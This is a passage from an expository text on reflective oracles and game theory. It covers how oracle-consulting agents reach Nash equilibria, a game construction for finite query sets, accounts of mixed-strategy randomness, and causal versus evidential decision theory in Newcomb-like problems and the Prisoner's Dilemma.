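In the last row, the oracle may answer 1 with probability 1/8, as the equilibrium requires. All three rows are consistent, so the equilibrium the hunters play depends on which reflective oracle they have.

The proof would fail if F consulted the oracle, because fixing the oracle's answers could then change the game. In the earlier example, a box makes the same query as the agent and shows the opposite of the oracle's answer, and the agent wins by matching the box. If the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.3, the box shows 1 with probability 0.7, so the agent's best response is to always take action 1. But if we fix the oracle's answer at 1 to make the agent do that, the box always shows 0 and the agent always loses.

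### Players with more than two actions

A player with more than two actions makes several pairwise comparisons, and an oracle that answers all of them correctly still produces an equilibrium. The agents may also play an equilibrium even if the oracle gets some comparisons wrong. Suppose actions 0, 1 and 2 have expected utilities 0.2, 0.5 and 1. If the oracle wrongly ranks action 0 above action 1, the agent still chooses action 2, because action 2 wins a correct comparison with either of them.

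Every equilibrium still comes from some reflective oracle. We fix the oracle's answer to each comparison to favor the better action. When actions tie, we set the answer's probabilities so that the agent mixes its best actions in the equilibrium's proportions. The existence theorem then guarantees correct answers to all other queries.

### Building a game from a set of queries

The forum post *probabilistic oracle machines and nash equilibria*, which announced a draft of the joint paper, described its subject as an equivalence. The theorem above gives one direction, using oracles to find equilibria. For the other direction, Fallenstein and colleagues take a finite set of queries and build a game whose equilibria give reflective answers to them.

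The set R of queries must be closed, meaning that the machines in R consult the oracle only about queries in R. It must also be bounded, meaning that for some number B, no machine in R makes more than B oracle calls in a run. Both conditions must hold whatever the oracle answers.

The most direct construction would have one player for each query (M, p) in R, and the player's probability of taking action 1 would be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to that query. The player would get utility p for action 0. For action 1, it would get utility equal to the probability that M outputs 1 given the answers that the players supply, so it would prefer action 1 exactly when that probability is above p.

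This direct construction fails for the liar machine M = 1 − O(M, 0.5) because the player's own choice changes the answer that M receives. The single player gets a payoff of 0.5 for action 0. If the player chooses action 1, M receives the answer 1 and outputs 0, so the payoff is 0. The player therefore always chooses action 0. But if the oracle always answers 0, M always outputs 1, and the oracle is wrong.

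Using one player per query would also not give independent answers when a machine repeats a query. Consider a machine T that makes the query (T, 0.5) twice, and outputs 0 if both answers are 1 and 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, independently each time, then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². A reflective oracle must make this probability exactly 0.5, so x is 1/√2, or about 0.707. If a single action supplied both answers, T would output 1 with probability 1 − x, and x would be 0.5. An oracle that answers 1 with probability 0.5 is wrong about T, because its two answers are independent and T therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.75.

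The solution is to give each query a main player, whose strategy sets the oracle's answer probability, and B copy players, who supply the answers that the machines receive. Each copy player has an auxiliary player that ensures it uses the same probabilities as the main player. This gives 2B + 1 players for each query, and n(2B + 1) for n queries.

The copy player gets 1 for choosing the same action as the auxiliary player, and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player gets 1 if it chooses the same action as the main player and the copy player chooses a different one, and 0 otherwise.

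Let s be the probability that the main player chooses action 1, and c the probability that the copy player does. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is c(1 − s) from action 0 and s(1 − c) from action 1, so action 0 is better by c − s. If c were greater than s, the auxiliary player would always choose action 0, and the copy player would then do the same. That would make c equal to 0, which contradicts c > s. If c were less than s, both would always choose action 1, which would make c equal to 1 and contradict c < s. So c = s in every equilibrium.

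The main player for a query (M, p) always receives p for action 0. M's probability of outputting 1 is a sum of terms, each a constant times a product of answer probabilities. The payoff for action 1 is the sum of the constants from those terms whose corresponding copy players all choose action 1. For T, the probability is 1 − x², so the payoff for action 1 is 0 if both copy players choose action 1 and 1 otherwise. The copy players choose independently, so the expected payoff is 1 − s², which equals T's probability of outputting 1.

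At an equilibrium, each main player chooses action 1 if its machine outputs 1 with probability above p, and action 0 if that probability is below p. An oracle that answers each query with the corresponding main player's probabilities is therefore reflective on R.

### The liar machine as a three-player game

The liar machine M gives the smallest interesting case. R contains only the query (M, 0.5), and M makes one oracle call, about that same query. So n and B are both 1, and the game has 1 × (2 × 1 + 1) = 3 players.

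| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Main | 0.5 for action 0; for action 1, 1 if the copy player chooses 0 and 0 if the copy player chooses 1 |
| Copy | 1 if its action matches the auxiliary player's, 0 otherwise |
| Auxiliary | 1 if its action matches the main player's and the copy player's does not, 0 otherwise |

At equilibrium, the main player and the copy player both choose action 1 with probability s. Action 1 gives the main player an expected payoff of 1 − s, which is the probability that the liar machine outputs 1, and action 0 gives 0.5. The main player's strategy must therefore meet the same conditions as the oracle's answer to the liar machine's query, so s must be 0.5.

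In the game's only equilibrium, the auxiliary player must also choose each action half the time, because the copy player would otherwise have a reason to favour one action.

For the self-confirming machine, we only have to reverse the main player's payoff for action 1, so that it is 1 when the copy player chooses 1. At equilibrium, the main player can then choose action 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, which are the three consistent answers for that machine.

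We can also apply the construction to a game's own comparison machines. In Matching Pennies, E₁ simulates the world once for each action and consults the oracle about E₂ each time. E₂ does the same, but consults the oracle about E₁. The two queries therefore form a closed set with B = 2, and the construction gives a game with 2 × 5 = 10 players. In every equilibrium of this larger game, the two main players each choose heads and tails with equal probability, as in the original game.

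### How the two directions fit together

The existence of a reflective oracle implies Nash's theorem for games with rational payoffs, because agents who use the oracle play an equilibrium. Conversely, Nash's theorem implies that every finite, closed and bounded set of queries has an oracle that is reflective on it. The two existence results are therefore equivalent for such sets.

The game construction does not cover all queries at once. For example, a machine that picks any program at random and asks the oracle about it could make any of infinitely many queries, so it belongs to no finite closed set. The general existence proof therefore needs a fixed-point theorem that works in infinitely many dimensions.

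Unlike the general proof, the construction for finite sets lets any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria find reflective answers. But this may be slow. Goldberg explains that finding an equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, in which every problem has a solution that is easy to check but seems hard to find. The standard example is a huge network of one-way links in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given the start of one path, the task is to find an end of some path, and following the links one by one could take exponentially many steps. Two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss are an exception, because linear programming solves them efficiently, as Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2008) note in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games*.

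Each agent makes only a few oracle calls to find its own best action. It does not calculate an equilibrium from the payoffs, and it need not assume that the others are playing one. The oracle makes the agents' choices consistent with one another. Assuming an oracle that is right about all the agents' comparisons is therefore as strong as assuming that their strategies are in equilibrium. The advantage of starting from the oracle is that its definition is a condition on answers about programs in general and does not mention players, strategies or payoffs. Nash equilibrium follows from this condition when some of those programs are agents looking for their best actions.

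## Where the randomness of mixed strategies comes from

When two agents each ask a reflective oracle for their best action in Matching Pennies, each shows heads half the time, although neither has a coin flip in its code or tries to be unpredictable. Without an oracle, it is harder to explain why anyone would play this way, because a player who mixes in equilibrium would do just as well by always choosing one of the actions in the mix.

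### The indifference puzzle

A player who mixes in equilibrium is indifferent between the actions in the mixture, and would do just as well by always taking one of them or by changing the proportions. This raises the question of why the player would randomise at all, and why they would use exactly the odds that leave the opponent indifferent. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, remarks that a player's mixing only keeps the others from deviating, and that "for himself, randomizing is unnecessary". He also finds it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip.

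Some people do randomise on purpose. Tax authorities, for example, audit at random to deter evasion. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein debate such cases in *Mixed, Correlated, and Evolutionary Equilibrium*, a chapter of their 1994 textbook. Rubinstein argues that mixed equilibrium misses the authorities' motive, because they want taxpayers to know the audit rate and respond to it, whereas in a mixed equilibrium they are indifferent between auditing and not auditing. Osborne replies that the audit rate is the same whether the authorities move first or at the same time as the taxpayer. He adds that when players' interests are strictly opposed, an equilibrium strategy can give the best payoff a player can guarantee. In ordinary Matching Pennies, tossing a fair coin guarantees winning half the time, and any other strategy does worse against an opponent who guesses it.

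This gives a player a reason to mix with particular odds, but it does not explain the equilibrium odds in every game. In the uneven game below, the odds with the best guarantee are not the equilibrium odds.

### An uneven game

Suppose player A gets 2 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, while player B gets 1 for any mismatch. All other payoffs are 0.

| | B: heads | B: tails |
|---|---|---|
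| **A: heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let a and b be the probabilities that the oracle answers "heads" to A and to B. The comparison machines need utilities between 0 and 1, so we divide A's payoffs by 2. Heads then gives A an expected utility of b, and tails gives (1 − b)/2. Heads gives B 1 − a, and tails gives a. The machines' probabilities of outputting 1, which stands for heads, are

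P(E_A = 1) = (b − (1 − b)/2 + 1) / 2 = (3b + 1)/4

P(E_B = 1) = ((1 − a) − a + 1) / 2 = 1 − a.

E_A outputs 1 with probability 1/2 when b is 1/3. If b were higher, the oracle would always answer "heads" to A, so E_B would never output 1 and b would be 0, a contradiction. If b were lower, the oracle would always answer "tails" to A, so E_B would always output 1 and b would be 1, also a contradiction. So b is 1/3. The oracle therefore answers B at random, which it may do only if E_B outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a is 1/2.

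Both agents ask the oracle about a threshold of one half, and neither program contains the number 1/3. That number comes from requiring the oracle to answer both agents correctly.

The agents' code also removes the first half of the puzzle, because the agents need no further reason to randomise. Each agent follows the oracle's answer whether or not its actions tie. As Benya_Fallenstein explained in 2014, the randomness in the oracle's answers makes the agents' choices random.

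Other odds would make the oracle's answers inconsistent, which settles the second half of the puzzle. Suppose the oracle answered "heads" to A with probability 0.6. If b is 1/3, this is a correct answer to A's query, because A's actions tie. But E_B outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle must always answer "tails" to B. Then b is 0 and E_A falls to 1/4, so the oracle must always answer "tails" to A, which contradicts the assumed 0.6. The oracle's odds for A are therefore fixed by what it must answer to B, and A need not care whether B is indifferent.

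A maximizes its guaranteed expected payoff by showing heads with probability 1/3, which gives it 2/3 in the original units whatever B does. The equilibrium probability of 1/2 also gives A 2/3 against B's equilibrium strategy, but only 1/2 if B always shows tails. An agent that maximized its guaranteed expected payoff would therefore show heads less often than one that asks the oracle for its best action.

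### Whose payoffs set whose odds

Increasing A's prize for matching on heads makes B show heads less often but leaves A's probability of heads unchanged. Let that prize be k instead of 2. A is then indifferent, with E_A at one half, when kb = 1 − b, so b = 1/(k + 1). Raising k from 2 to 9 lowers B's probability of heads from 1/3 to 1/10. A's probability stays at 1/2 because B's payoffs have not changed, so E_B is still at one half when a is 1/2.

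Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, show the same effect with a guard who may sleep on duty and an officer who may inspect. A harsher punishment for sleeping leaves the guard's equilibrium strategy unchanged and makes the officer inspect less. If the officer's payoff for catching a sleeping guard rises from 1 to 9, the guard's probability of sleeping falls from one half to one tenth.

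People do not reliably follow this pattern. Osborne and Rubinstein report results for a close variant of the uneven game, in which player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. In equilibrium, each player takes the action with the larger prize a third of the time. In the results, 65% of 2,049 people in the role of player 1 took it, while 82% of 1,780 people in the role of player 2 avoided it. Against those opponents, the action with the larger prize earned player 1 an average of 2 × 0.18 = 0.36, and the other action earned 0.82. Most people in that role therefore chose the worse action, which agents with a reflective oracle would never do.

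### Harsanyi's purification

John Harsanyi proposed in 1973 that players' choices look random to others because their payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, and each player sees only their own variation. Each player has a definite best action on each occasion, so nobody needs to randomize.

In the uneven game, suppose A gets an extra εx for showing heads and B gets an extra εy. Here ε is a small positive number, and x and y are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1. Only A knows x, and only B knows y. In the original units, A shows heads when 2b + εx is greater than 1 − b, and B shows heads when 1 − a + εy is greater than a. The probabilities of heads are therefore

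a = 1/2 + (3b − 1)/(2ε)

b = 1/2 + (1 − 2a)/(2ε).

With ε = 0.1, the solution is a ≈ 0.517 and b ≈ 0.334. With ε = 0.01, it is a ≈ 0.502 and b ≈ 0.333. As the variations shrink, the probabilities approach their equilibrium values of 1/2 and 1/3. At ε = 0.1, B shows heads whenever y is above about 0.33, which happens a third of the time.

Harsanyi's purification theorem generalizes this to almost every finite game and to any small payoff variations that are independent between players and have smooth enough distributions. Almost every mixed equilibrium is the limit, as the variations shrink to zero, of equilibria in which each player takes a strictly best action. Conversely, if such a sequence converges, its limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

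Purification removes the indifference, but it still assumes that the players are in equilibrium. B's cutoff of 0.33 is best only if A shows heads with probability 0.517, and A does so only if B uses that cutoff. The oracle account explains how the players come to be in equilibrium, but it needs exact ties, which Harsanyi's variations almost always break. Foster and Young argued that because such ties are so easily broken, rational players often cannot learn to predict each other.

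*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines Harsanyi's approach with the older idea that players mix to conceal their choices. It assumes each player sees some chance that the opponent will find out their mixed strategy. In the uneven game, if A always took the same action and B found out, A would get nothing. If A showed heads slightly less than half the time, B would respond by always showing heads, and A would get almost 1. Even a small chance of discovery therefore gives A a reason to mix with odds close to 1/2. Similarly, if A has found out B's strategy, B does best by showing heads slightly more than a third of the time.

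### Mixed strategies as other people's beliefs

Another response is that the probabilities describe what the other players expect. On Aumann's view, players of Matching Pennies know exactly what they will do. Each assigns probability one half to each of the other's actions, and knows that the other does the same. In the uneven game, the 1/3 would be A's probability that B shows heads, and B would have decided which side to show.

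This view needs no coin flips or payoff variations, but it predicts little. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook chapter points out that it requires only that each player take some best response to the equilibrium beliefs. In the uneven game, both actions are best responses for both players, so the view allows any outcome. B could show tails in every game without contradicting it, as long as A kept expecting heads a third of the time.

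Aumann himself calls mixed equilibrium "quite special and rather unnatural" under this interpretation. It requires players to act as if they all had the same beliefs about what each player will do and those beliefs were common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger later worked out what players have to know for their beliefs to form an equilibrium.

With a reflective oracle, the probability one agent assigns to another's action is also the frequency of that action. A's world program contains B's code, which calls the oracle, so B has a 1/3 chance of showing heads in A's model. B makes the same call when it acts, so it would show heads about a third of the time over many independent plays with this oracle. The agents' beliefs agree because they all come from the same oracle.

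### Does the oracle only move the randomness?

B shows heads a third of the time because an oracle outputs "heads" a third of the time. One can object that this doesn't explain why the oracle outputs "heads" that often.

Rubinstein raises a similar objection to another account of mixing, in which players act on moods that have no effect on their payoffs. For example, two people want to go to a concert together, but player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. Each has three equally likely moods. If player 1 chooses Bach in two of them and player 2 chooses Bach in one, they play the game's mixed equilibrium without flipping coins. Rubinstein objects that people usually have reasons for what they do. He also finds such an equilibrium fragile, because if a manager sets prices according to what she ate for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset the market. Osborne answers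 that people who choose between equally attractive options often say they just felt like it.

The oracle account better explains why an agent would randomise between equally good actions. An agent that follows the oracle takes a best action in every environment, including those where one action is strictly better. The agent cannot recognise ties, so it has a good reason to follow the oracle even when the oracle's answer is random.

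Fragility is also less of a problem. If A's prize for matching on heads changes from 2 to 9, the comparison machines change, so the agents make new queries. A reflective oracle answers these correctly too, so B's probability becomes 1/10 without a period of adjustment. Players who acted on their moods would have to find a new pattern. However, this advantage comes from assuming an oracle that is right about every program, and the theory does not describe how it would become so.

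The best reply to the objection that reflective oracles only relocate the randomness is that neither the need for randomness nor the odds depend on a theory of players. The liar machine has no payoffs and no opponent, yet every reflective oracle must answer its query at random. Such cases arise for any oracle that has to answer questions about programs that consult it. The odds need no extra assumption either, since in the uneven game we derived 1/2 and 1/3 from the requirement that the oracle never give a wrong answer.

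This reply explains why the oracle randomises and with what odds, but it still assumes that the oracle can produce random answers and that its answers to separate calls are independent. It also doesn't explain why players without such an oracle would randomise. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a player whose strategy is private to play an equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, someone whose opponent usually chooses rock might naturally choose paper rather than randomise.

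### When consistency forces the odds

The uneven game determines the oracle's odds, but other games allow more than one set of odds. Each pair in the table gives the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 take their first action. The last column shows which pairs remain as limits of equilibria when we add small payoff variations like those above.

| Game | Odds a reflective oracle may use | Odds left by small payoff variations |
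|---|---|---|
| Uneven Matching Pennies | (1/2, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/3) |
| Bach or Stravinsky: a shared choice pays 2 to the player who prefers it and 1 to the other; otherwise both get 0 | (1, 1), (0, 0), (2/3, 1/3) | All three |
| Both get 1 if both take the first action, otherwise 0 | (1, 1), (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Both always get 0 | Any pair | (1/2, 1/2) |

In Bach or Stravinsky, consistency does not decide whether the oracle randomises. But if it does, the odds must be 2/3 and 1/3.

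In the third game, a reflective oracle may have both players always take the second action. Each gets 0 and would still get 0 by switching alone, so both comparison machines output 1 with probability one half, and the oracle may give either answer. Payoff variations rule this out, because they sometimes lead a player to take the first action, which gives the other a reason to take it too.

In the last game, every query is a tie, so consistency allows any probability. The variations give 1/2 only because they favour each action equally often. Other variations give other probabilities, as Osborne and Rubinstein note in an exercise on such games.

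The oracle rarely has such complete freedom. Harsanyi's *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* gave a new proof that almost all finite games have a finite, odd number of equilibria. The exceptions have measure zero, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never produce one. In almost every game, the oracle's odds therefore come from a finite list. But exceptions are easy to construct. For example, a player choosing between two identical doors faces a tie whatever anyone else does. If the choice also makes no difference to the other players, the oracle can randomize between the doors with any probability.

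## Why the best response is a causal one

A best-response agent compares its actions while holding the other agents' strategies fixed, as the definition of Nash equilibrium requires. This comparison is less obviously right when the agents run the same code or predict one another. It comes from causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an action only by what it causes.

### Replacing one agent's output

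Agent i's comparison machine evaluates action a using the program Wᵢ(a), which replaces the agent's output with a. Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of a robot in a cellular automaton. The robot simulates what would happen if a given action replaced the output signal of its decision-making component. The replacement affects everything downstream of the signal, such as the robot's arm and whatever the arm moves, but leaves the robot's source code and every other program's call to the oracle unchanged. Another agent can therefore contain agent i's code, or predict agent i by making the same query, and still act with the same probabilities in Wᵢ(0) and Wᵢ(1).

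Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives CDT's formula for the expected utility of an action A:

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K).

The sum is over hypotheses K about how the outcomes the agent cares about depend on its action. In a game with simultaneous moves, K lists the other players' actions, and P(K) is the probability that the oracle's answers lead to those actions. Evidential decision theory instead uses P(K | A), the probability of K given that the agent takes action A, so it also favors actions that indicate good outcomes without causing them.

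The two rules disagree in Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the agent will also take a second box, which holds $1,000. Let action 1 be taking both boxes, and let the predictor make the same query as the agent, (E, 1/2). If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the closed box is full with probability 1 − x in both W_A(0) and W_A(1), so taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever x is. After we divide the payoffs by 1,001,000, E outputs 1 with probability about 0.5005. Since this exceeds 1/2, a reflective oracle must answer 1 to both the agent and the predictor, so the agent finds the closed box empty and gets $1,000.

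### The Prisoner's Dilemma between best-response agents

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure with two agents. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Each would like the other to share, but does better by not sharing. In the table, cooperating means sharing and defecting means not sharing.

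| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let action 1 be defecting, divide the payoffs by 3, and let s be the probability that the other player defects. Then

U(1) = (3 − 2s)/3

U(0) = (2 − 2s)/3

P(E = 1) = (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3.

The probability s cancels out, so the comparison machine outputs 1 two thirds of the time whatever answer the oracle gives the other player. Every reflective oracle must therefore give answers that make both agents defect. Each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

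The game is symmetric, so we can make the agents exact copies that put the same query to the oracle, and the calculation does not change. To evaluate cooperation, the comparison machine runs a world in which one copy cooperates while the other makes its usual oracle call and defects. The cooperator gets 0 in that world, but that world never occurs, because the oracle answers this query the same way every time and the copies always act alike.

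A reader of the 2014 forum post asked whether its framework would lead to mutual defection in this game. Benya_Fallenstein replied that it would, because the agents play Nash equilibria, and added that this was not meant as a desirable feature.

### Actions that are still best once chosen

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed ratifiability as a way for evidential decision theory to avoid the choices that CDT considers mistaken. A ratifiable act is one that is optimal if chosen. To make this precise, Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines the causal expected utility of A on the supposition that the agent takes B:

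U(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) u(A, K).

An action A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. The agent first supposes that it takes A and updates its beliefs, then asks whether switching would have better effects. In the dilemma between copies, only defection is ratifiable. If I suppose that I cooperate, I infer that my copy does too, so switching would raise my payoff from 2 to 3. If I suppose that I defect, I infer that my copy also defects, so switching would lower my payoff from 1 to 0.

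Fallenstein and colleagues call this condition self-ratification, a term they take from James Joyce and Allan Gibbard's 1998 chapter "Causal Decision Theory". Their example is Matching Pennies between players who predict each other accurately. Player 1 wins if the coins match, but neither heads nor tails is ratifiable for player 1 because player 2 will have foreseen the choice and shown the other side.

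Now suppose player 1 chooses a mixture, and player 2 foresees the odds but not the result. If player 1 shows heads 60% of the time, player 2 always shows tails. Player 1 then wins 40% of the time but could win every time by showing tails, so this mixture is not ratifiable. If both players flip fair coins, player 1 wins half the time and would do no better by showing heads or tails, so the flip is ratifiable. But player 2 could also best respond to a fair coin by always showing heads. Player 1 would then prefer heads, and the flip would no longer be ratifiable.

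Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls such a mixture uniquely but weakly self-ratifying. It is the only strategy that is a best choice for someone who adopts it, but its alternatives are then equally good. Gibbard argues that this can happen without an opponent. Suppose smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, which also makes them reckless enough to smoke. The higher the chance I give myself of smoking, the more likely I am to have the gene. At some intermediate chance, smoking and abstaining look equally good, and that mixture is ratifiable. This happens because the choice is evidence about something it cannot affect, whether a gene or another player's strategy. The example fits the idea behind reflective oracles that players need no special treatment.

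### How reflectivity differs from ratifiability

Fallenstein and colleagues say that the constraints a reflective oracle puts on mixed strategies are similar to self-ratification. With two agents, each strategy is a best response to the other, so agent 1's strategy is still best if we suppose that agent 1 plays it and agent 2 has responded to it.

However, a best-response agent makes one query about a comparison machine that contains no conditional probabilities. It does not suppose each option in turn and update on it, as a deliberator looking for a ratifiable act would. The consistency requirement applies to the oracle, which has to answer all the agents' queries correctly at once.

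Because oracle calls are independent, player 1's own action gives it no information about the oracle's answer to player 2. For every action that an agent sometimes takes, P(K | A) therefore equals P(K), and the causal and evidential formulas agree. In Matching Pennies, player 1 could learn that it is about to show heads and still have no reason to switch. It would have a reason only if player 2 could foresee the result of the oracle's coin flip.

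In Skyrms's "Mean Demon", a demon predicts which of two acts I will choose. I lose $50 if it correctly predicts act 1, $100 if it correctly predicts act 2, and nothing if it is wrong. Neither act is ratifiable if the demon is always right. If the demon has to make its own call to a reflective oracle, the oracle must choose act 1 with probability 2/3. The demon then predicts correctly 5/9 of the time, and each act has an expected loss of about $33. If the demon could foresee the result of my randomisation each time, the same odds would cost me about $67 on average. Skyrms warns that we can't assume a ratifiable option exists, since randomising might be costly or the demon might predict its result. The definition of a reflective oracle excludes the second possibility because it makes separate calls independent.

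The causal and evidential formulas can still differ for actions the agent never takes, because P(K | A) is undefined when A has probability zero. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is such an action. The causal comparison still gives it a value, because W_A(0) runs whether or not the agent ever outputs 0. An evidential variant of the oracle would have to supply the missing conditional probability.

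Ratifiability also does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium by itself. Skyrms shows that players who share the same probabilities and are sure to take ratifiable acts are in a correlated equilibrium, where their actions may be statistically dependent.

### Deliberation that settles on an equilibrium

Reflectivity describes a consistent set of strategies but no process by which players could reach it. Skyrms developed a theory of such a process, which *Dynamic Deliberation* (Harper 1993) explains and criticises. An undecided player has a probability for each of their own acts and compares each act's expected utility with that of the current mixture. The player then revises the probabilities by some rule and repeats the comparison. A rule "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an act only when that act is better than the current mixture, and raises the total probability of all such acts.

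For games, Skyrms assumes that everyone's starting probabilities and rules for deliberating are common knowledge, so each player can repeat the others' calculations and use the results as forecasts. He proved that under these assumptions deliberation has come to rest for every player exactly when their final strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

One rule, the Darwin dynamic, multiplies an act's probability by the ratio of the act's expected utility to that of the current mixture. Suppose two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma each start with a 0.5 probability of defecting. Defecting has an expected payoff of 2, cooperating 1, and the mixture 1.5, so the probability of defecting rises to 0.5 × 2/1.5 ≈ 0.667. Over the next three steps it rises to 0.833, 0.952 and 0.996. The two copies' probabilities change together, but each calculation holds the other copy's current probability fixed, so neither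 copy counts the other's cooperation as a benefit of cooperating. This makes the process causal in the same way as the comparison machine.

Harper objects that the starting point can lead players to a poor equilibrium. In his example, player 1 can choose A, which guarantees 0.6, or choose L or R. If player 1 doesn't choose A, player 2 chooses l or r, knowing only that A was not chosen. L gives player 1 a payoff of 1 if player 2 chooses l and 0 if player 2 chooses r, while R gives 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Player 2 prefers l against L and r against R. If all acts start out equally likely, L and R each have an expected payoff of 0.5, so player 1 moves towards A while player 2 stays evenly split between l and r.

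Harper argues that player 2 should instead reason about why player 1 would give up 0.6. Player 1 would not do so to play R, because player 2's best reply to R would leave player 1 with only 0.2. Player 2 should therefore infer L and choose l, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1. By this argument, A is not ratifiable. But A and player 2's even split still form a Nash equilibrium of the normal-form game, so some reflective oracle produces it too.

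### When the only ratifiable option is a bad one

Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, describes a more serious objection, due to Skyrms, that the only ratifiable option may be plainly irrational. Suppose an almost perfect predictor has filled a black box and a white box, and I may open one of them or neither. My payoff depends on the prediction as follows.

| Prediction | Open black | Open white | Open neither |
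|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2 | $1,000,000 | 1 cent |
| White | $1,000 | $1 | 1 cent |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | 1 cent |

If I suppose I will open the black box, the white one probably holds a million dollars. If I suppose I will open the white box, the black one probably holds $1,000. So neither choice is ratifiable. If I suppose I will open neither, both boxes are probably empty and one cent is the best I can get. Opening neither is the only ratifiable act, but I could be almost sure of at least a dollar by opening either box.

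Schwarz replies that we choose between states of mind, including states of indecision, which we can represent as mixtures. On this view, being undecided between the boxes but leaning towards white is also ratifiable, and is better than opening neither. Schwarz suggests choosing the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility, supposing one chooses it, but remains unsure what to say if the predictor severely punishes indecision.

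We can test this reply by letting the predictor run a best-response agent's code with a reflective oracle. One consistent set of answers makes the agent open the black box about 0.1% of the time and the white box otherwise. Each box is then worth about $999 on average. But another consistent set of answers makes the agent always open neither box. The predictor then leaves both boxes empty, and every comparison correctly favours the one cent. Schwarz's rule would exclude this outcome, but a best-response agent only follows the oracle's answers, so it cannot apply the rule.

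Punishing indecision would not stop the agent from randomising. A predictor could detect indecision by running the agent's code several times, but the result would not depend on which action the comparison machine substituted for the agent's output. The expected penalty would therefore be the same for every action and would cancel out in the comparison.

### Programs that cooperate by reading each other

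Tennenholtz has each player submit a program that can read the other player's program. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and get 2. If one player submits any other program, the other player's program defects, and the deviating player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by deviating, so this is a program equilibrium.

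Tennenholtz's general theorem covers every game. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to. Any combination of mixed strategies that gives every player at least their threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. The programs play those strategies if all their texts match, and otherwise hold the deviating player to the threat point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's threat point is 1. Two programs that each cooperate half the time give their players 1.5 on average, so they can also be in equilibrium.

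A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is fragile, since a single extra space in one text would make both programs defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that does not need an exact match. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) had already used provability logic to obtain cooperation between programs that read each other's source code. Christiano and Fallenstein co-wrote both that paper and the one on reflective oracles.

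Best-response agents also know each other's code, but they can't use that knowledge to reward cooperation. Each agent's program is fixed, and its comparison machine varies only the output. When a best-response agent meets Tennenholtz's program, the two texts differ, so Tennenholtz's program defects. It still defects in W_A(0), because W_A(0) changes the agent's output but not its text. The best-response agent therefore defects as well.

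An opponent that predicts the agent's action instead of comparing texts does not produce cooperation either. Suppose the opponent makes the same oracle query as the agent and takes whichever action the oracle returns. It would cooperate if the oracle's answer led the agent to cooperate. But the opponent makes the same query in both W_A(0) and W_A(1), so defecting still looks better to the agent by 1, and both defect.

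The result changes if the agents' actions are programs. Suppose each agent chooses between submitting Tennenholtz's program, as action 1, and submitting one that always defects. Two copies of Tennenholtz's program give each player a payoff of 2, and every other pair gives each player 1. If the other agent submits Tennenholtz's program with probability s, the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + s/6. Under a reflective oracle, both agents may therefore submit Tennenholtz's program and cooperate, or both may submit the defecting program, since each is indifferent when the other submits it. Causal reasoning can thus support cooperation when an agent chooses the text that its opponent reads, but not when that text is already settled.

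### Is defection a mistake?

The argument for defection is that it gives each player 1 more than cooperation would, whatever the other does. Someone who had seen the other player's action would advise a player to defect, whichever action it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the underlying principle that an account of rational choice must use causality to identify what makes a choice rational.

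Gibbard defends the causal view by separating two kinds of conditional. "If I am going to cooperate, my copy is going to cooperate" may be true, but a decision should depend on the second kind, "If I were to cooperate, my copy would cooperate." Gibbard imagines someone who is reliable at arithmetic, has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. If this person is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130, but that is no reason to mark $130, because marking it would not change the sum.

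The case against defection starts from the fact that two copies who know they will act alike each get 1 when they could have had 2. The comparison machine rejects cooperation because cooperating would give 0 if the other copy defected, but the copies never act differently. Gibbard's analogy is also imperfect, because the sum of 58 and 67 does not depend on how anyone calculates it, whereas both copies' actions come from the same program answering the same question. If that program led to cooperation, both copies would cooperate.

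A defender of CDT can reply that the program is already fixed when the agent acts, and that one run does not cause the other. On this view, the copies' poor result is a reason to want a different program beforehand, and an agent following CDT would choose one then if it could. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should treat its choice as settling only its own output or the output of every copy.

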